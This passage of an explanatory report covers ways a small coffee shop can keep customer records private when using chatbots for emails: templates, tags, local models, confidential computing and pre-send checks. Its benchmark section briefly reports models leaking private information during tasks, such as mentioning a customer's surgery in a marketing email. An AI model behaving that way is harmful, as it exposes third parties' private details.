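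They suggest that redaction may suit someone who wants help with casual emails and has little to hide, but not an employee working with confidential documents. The shop is closer to the second case. If redaction misses a detail, Maria bears the risk without having any say in whether to accept it.

The objection is strongest for free text, where sensitive facts can take any form. It is much weaker for a spreadsheet, because the shop already knows what each column contains and can delete the birthday column without using a model to detect birthdays.

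### The 2,000-customer list

If an employee ran the whole customer sheet through a redactor as plain text, and it missed names at the rate in Agyemang's test, 246 of the 2,000 names would reach the provider. With a merge-field template, no names would reach the provider as long as real rows stayed out of the chat, because there would be none to detect. The template is therefore a stronger safeguard than any redactor in these tests. If the chatbot needs to see the layout or a row that caused a fault, the employee can paste invented customers instead.

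Only the notes column is left, because it doesn't fit into a merge field. Suppose 600 customers have a note. In 200 of the notes, staff have written the customer's own name, in another 100 they have named somebody else, and a further 100 describe an illness or family trouble without naming anyone. These counts are invented, and the error rates come from tests on other kinds of text, so the results are only an illustration:

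| What the shop does with the notes | Names that reach the provider | Remarks on health or family that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Redacts with name recognition | About 37 of 300 | Nearly all 100 |
| Also searches for each customer's own name | About 12 of 300 | Nearly all 100 |
| Masks according to a written policy | No comparable figure | About 48 to 64 |
| Has a model rewrite each note twice | No comparable figure | About 19, with much of the harmless detail lost |
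| Replaces each note with a fixed tag | None | None |

The known-entity rule does well here because it handles the 200 notes that contain a name the shop already has. But better name detection doesn't improve the results in the last column of the table.

Fixed tags solve that problem because someone only has to choose which of a few harmless tags fits each note, such as "easy to clean", "small kitchen" or "none", rather than decide what to remove from it. At 20 seconds a note, 600 notes would take a little over three hours. A model on the shop's own computer could make a first pass, and since it could only choose from the list, its worst mistake would be a wrong tag.

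The shop could then have the chatbot write one template for each combination of the four product groups and three tags, twelve in all. Maria would get the version for grinder owners who want something easy to clean, and the provider would receive no information about her.

### Local models and protected hardware

If the shop does want an individual message for every customer, it can run the language model on its own computer, so the records never go to a provider. A model with four billion parameters needs about eight gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. If it wrote 20 tokens a second, the shop's 2,000 messages would take about four and a half hours, so the shop could run it overnight.

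Agyemang and colleagues tested a mixed system, in which a small local model first decided whether it could answer a prompt itself. The system kept 472 of the 500 identifier-heavy prompts on the computer. It redacted and rephrased the other 28 before sending them on, and no identifying detail left the computer intact. Nearly all of that protection came from not sending the prompts. The researchers didn't measure the quality of the local answers, and they note that a model of this size can't match the leading cloud models on complex tasks. Writing a short sales email isn't very complex, but none of the email trials tested a model this small on customer records.

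A local model protects customer records only if employees use it. Nirschl and colleagues point out that running one may be too demanding for small organisations, and that employees may go back to a public chatbot if they find it better or easier. Even when employees use the local model, the records are still exposed to security problems on the computer that runs it.

In confidential computing, the cloud company runs the model inside a sealed part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, which its own staff can't normally look into. Before sending any records, the shop's software requests a signed statement from the hardware identifying exactly which program is running inside. It sends the records only if that program matches the expected one. The model receives the full text, so the quality of its answers doesn't drop.

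This protects the records from the cloud company's employees and from other customers on the same machine. It doesn't protect them from a compromised hardware manufacturer, or from attackers who deduce secrets from a chip's timing or power use. Someone also has to inspect the program itself, because a program that stores every prompt would pass the signed-statement check if it was the one the shop expected. Agyemang's team built the checking step but not a complete service. A coffee shop would have to buy a ready-made service, because an employee can't add this protection to an ordinary chat window.

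In principle, encryption could remove the need to trust the hardware. With homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates on data it can't read and returns an answer that only the sender can decrypt. According to Agyemang's team, this takes 10,000 to 100,000 times the normal running time for models above 100 million parameters. An email that normally takes five seconds to generate would take between 14 hours and six days. Another method splits the data between several servers so that none holds all of it, but it needs operators who don't collude and is also much slower than normal.

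### Whether models protect other people's data

A well-trained chatbot might warn an employee who pastes in 2,000 customers' records. The provider would already have received those records, so a warning can't replace the other controls. But it might stop the employee from pasting a second batch, and a well-trained chatbot would also leave a customer's surgery out of the marketing email it writes to her.

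*IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models understand that data can belong to several people at once. It gave eight open models 97 short scenarios involving things like contact lists, group photos and shared calendars, in which someone was about to share data about people who hadn't agreed to it. Six models recognised more than 90 per cent of the time that the data concerned several people. The models were worse at saying who the others were, with seven scoring below 74 per cent. Five scored below 77 per cent on whether sharing was appropriate, while the two largest models from the Chinese Qwen family scored between 91 and 96 per cent.

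The highest scores are hard to interpret because the right answer to "does this data belong to several people?" was always yes, and the right answer to "is it appropriate to share it?" was always no. A model that always answered no would have scored perfectly on the second question. A fair test would include scenarios where sharing is appropriate, such as a shop giving a courier its customers' addresses. The models tested were also older open models, so the results don't carry over directly to today's ChatGPT or Claude.

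Hussain and colleagues only asked the models for judgements, whereas PrivacyLens, an earlier benchmark they describe, also gave models tasks to carry out. Its results showed that a model's answers to questions about privacy don't reliably predict how it behaves when carrying out instructions, and that leading models of the time leaked private information in over a quarter of their tasks. A chatbot that labels the surgery private when asked might therefore still write "we hope your husband is recovering well", particularly if the employee has asked for a warm, personal message and supplied the note. To prevent this, the shop has to leave the surgery out of the prompt.

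### Checks before sending

Organisations have a last chance to catch mistakes after the chatbot has finished. Bee Cheng Hiang, the Singapore company that exposed 95,000 customers' addresses, now sends its bulk emails to dummy accounts first and has two employees check them. Each measure addresses a fault in that one incident, and no trial shows how many mistakes they prevent.

A dummy account is an address that the shop controls and adds to the list as a customer. The shop needs at least two, because a test with one recipient can't show whether recipients can see each other's addresses. It can leave the purchase field empty for one of them, to check whether the template produces "we hope you are enjoying your" followed by nothing. It can mark another as unsubscribed. If the newsletter still arrives there, the unsubscribe list isn't being applied.

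Having a second person check the emails works best when there is little to read. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer can read twelve 120-word templates in about six minutes. Two thousand individual messages of the same length would take nearly 17 hours, so in practice the reviewer would read a sample. If the chatbot had invented a discount or a deadline in 1 per cent of the messages, a sample of 50 would have only about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

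Two people who check the same thing can make the same mistake. For example, a second reader of Bee Cheng Hiang's activity log would have found nothing wrong with it. It would be better for one person to read the text and the other to open the test emails and compare the recipient list with the current opt-out list.
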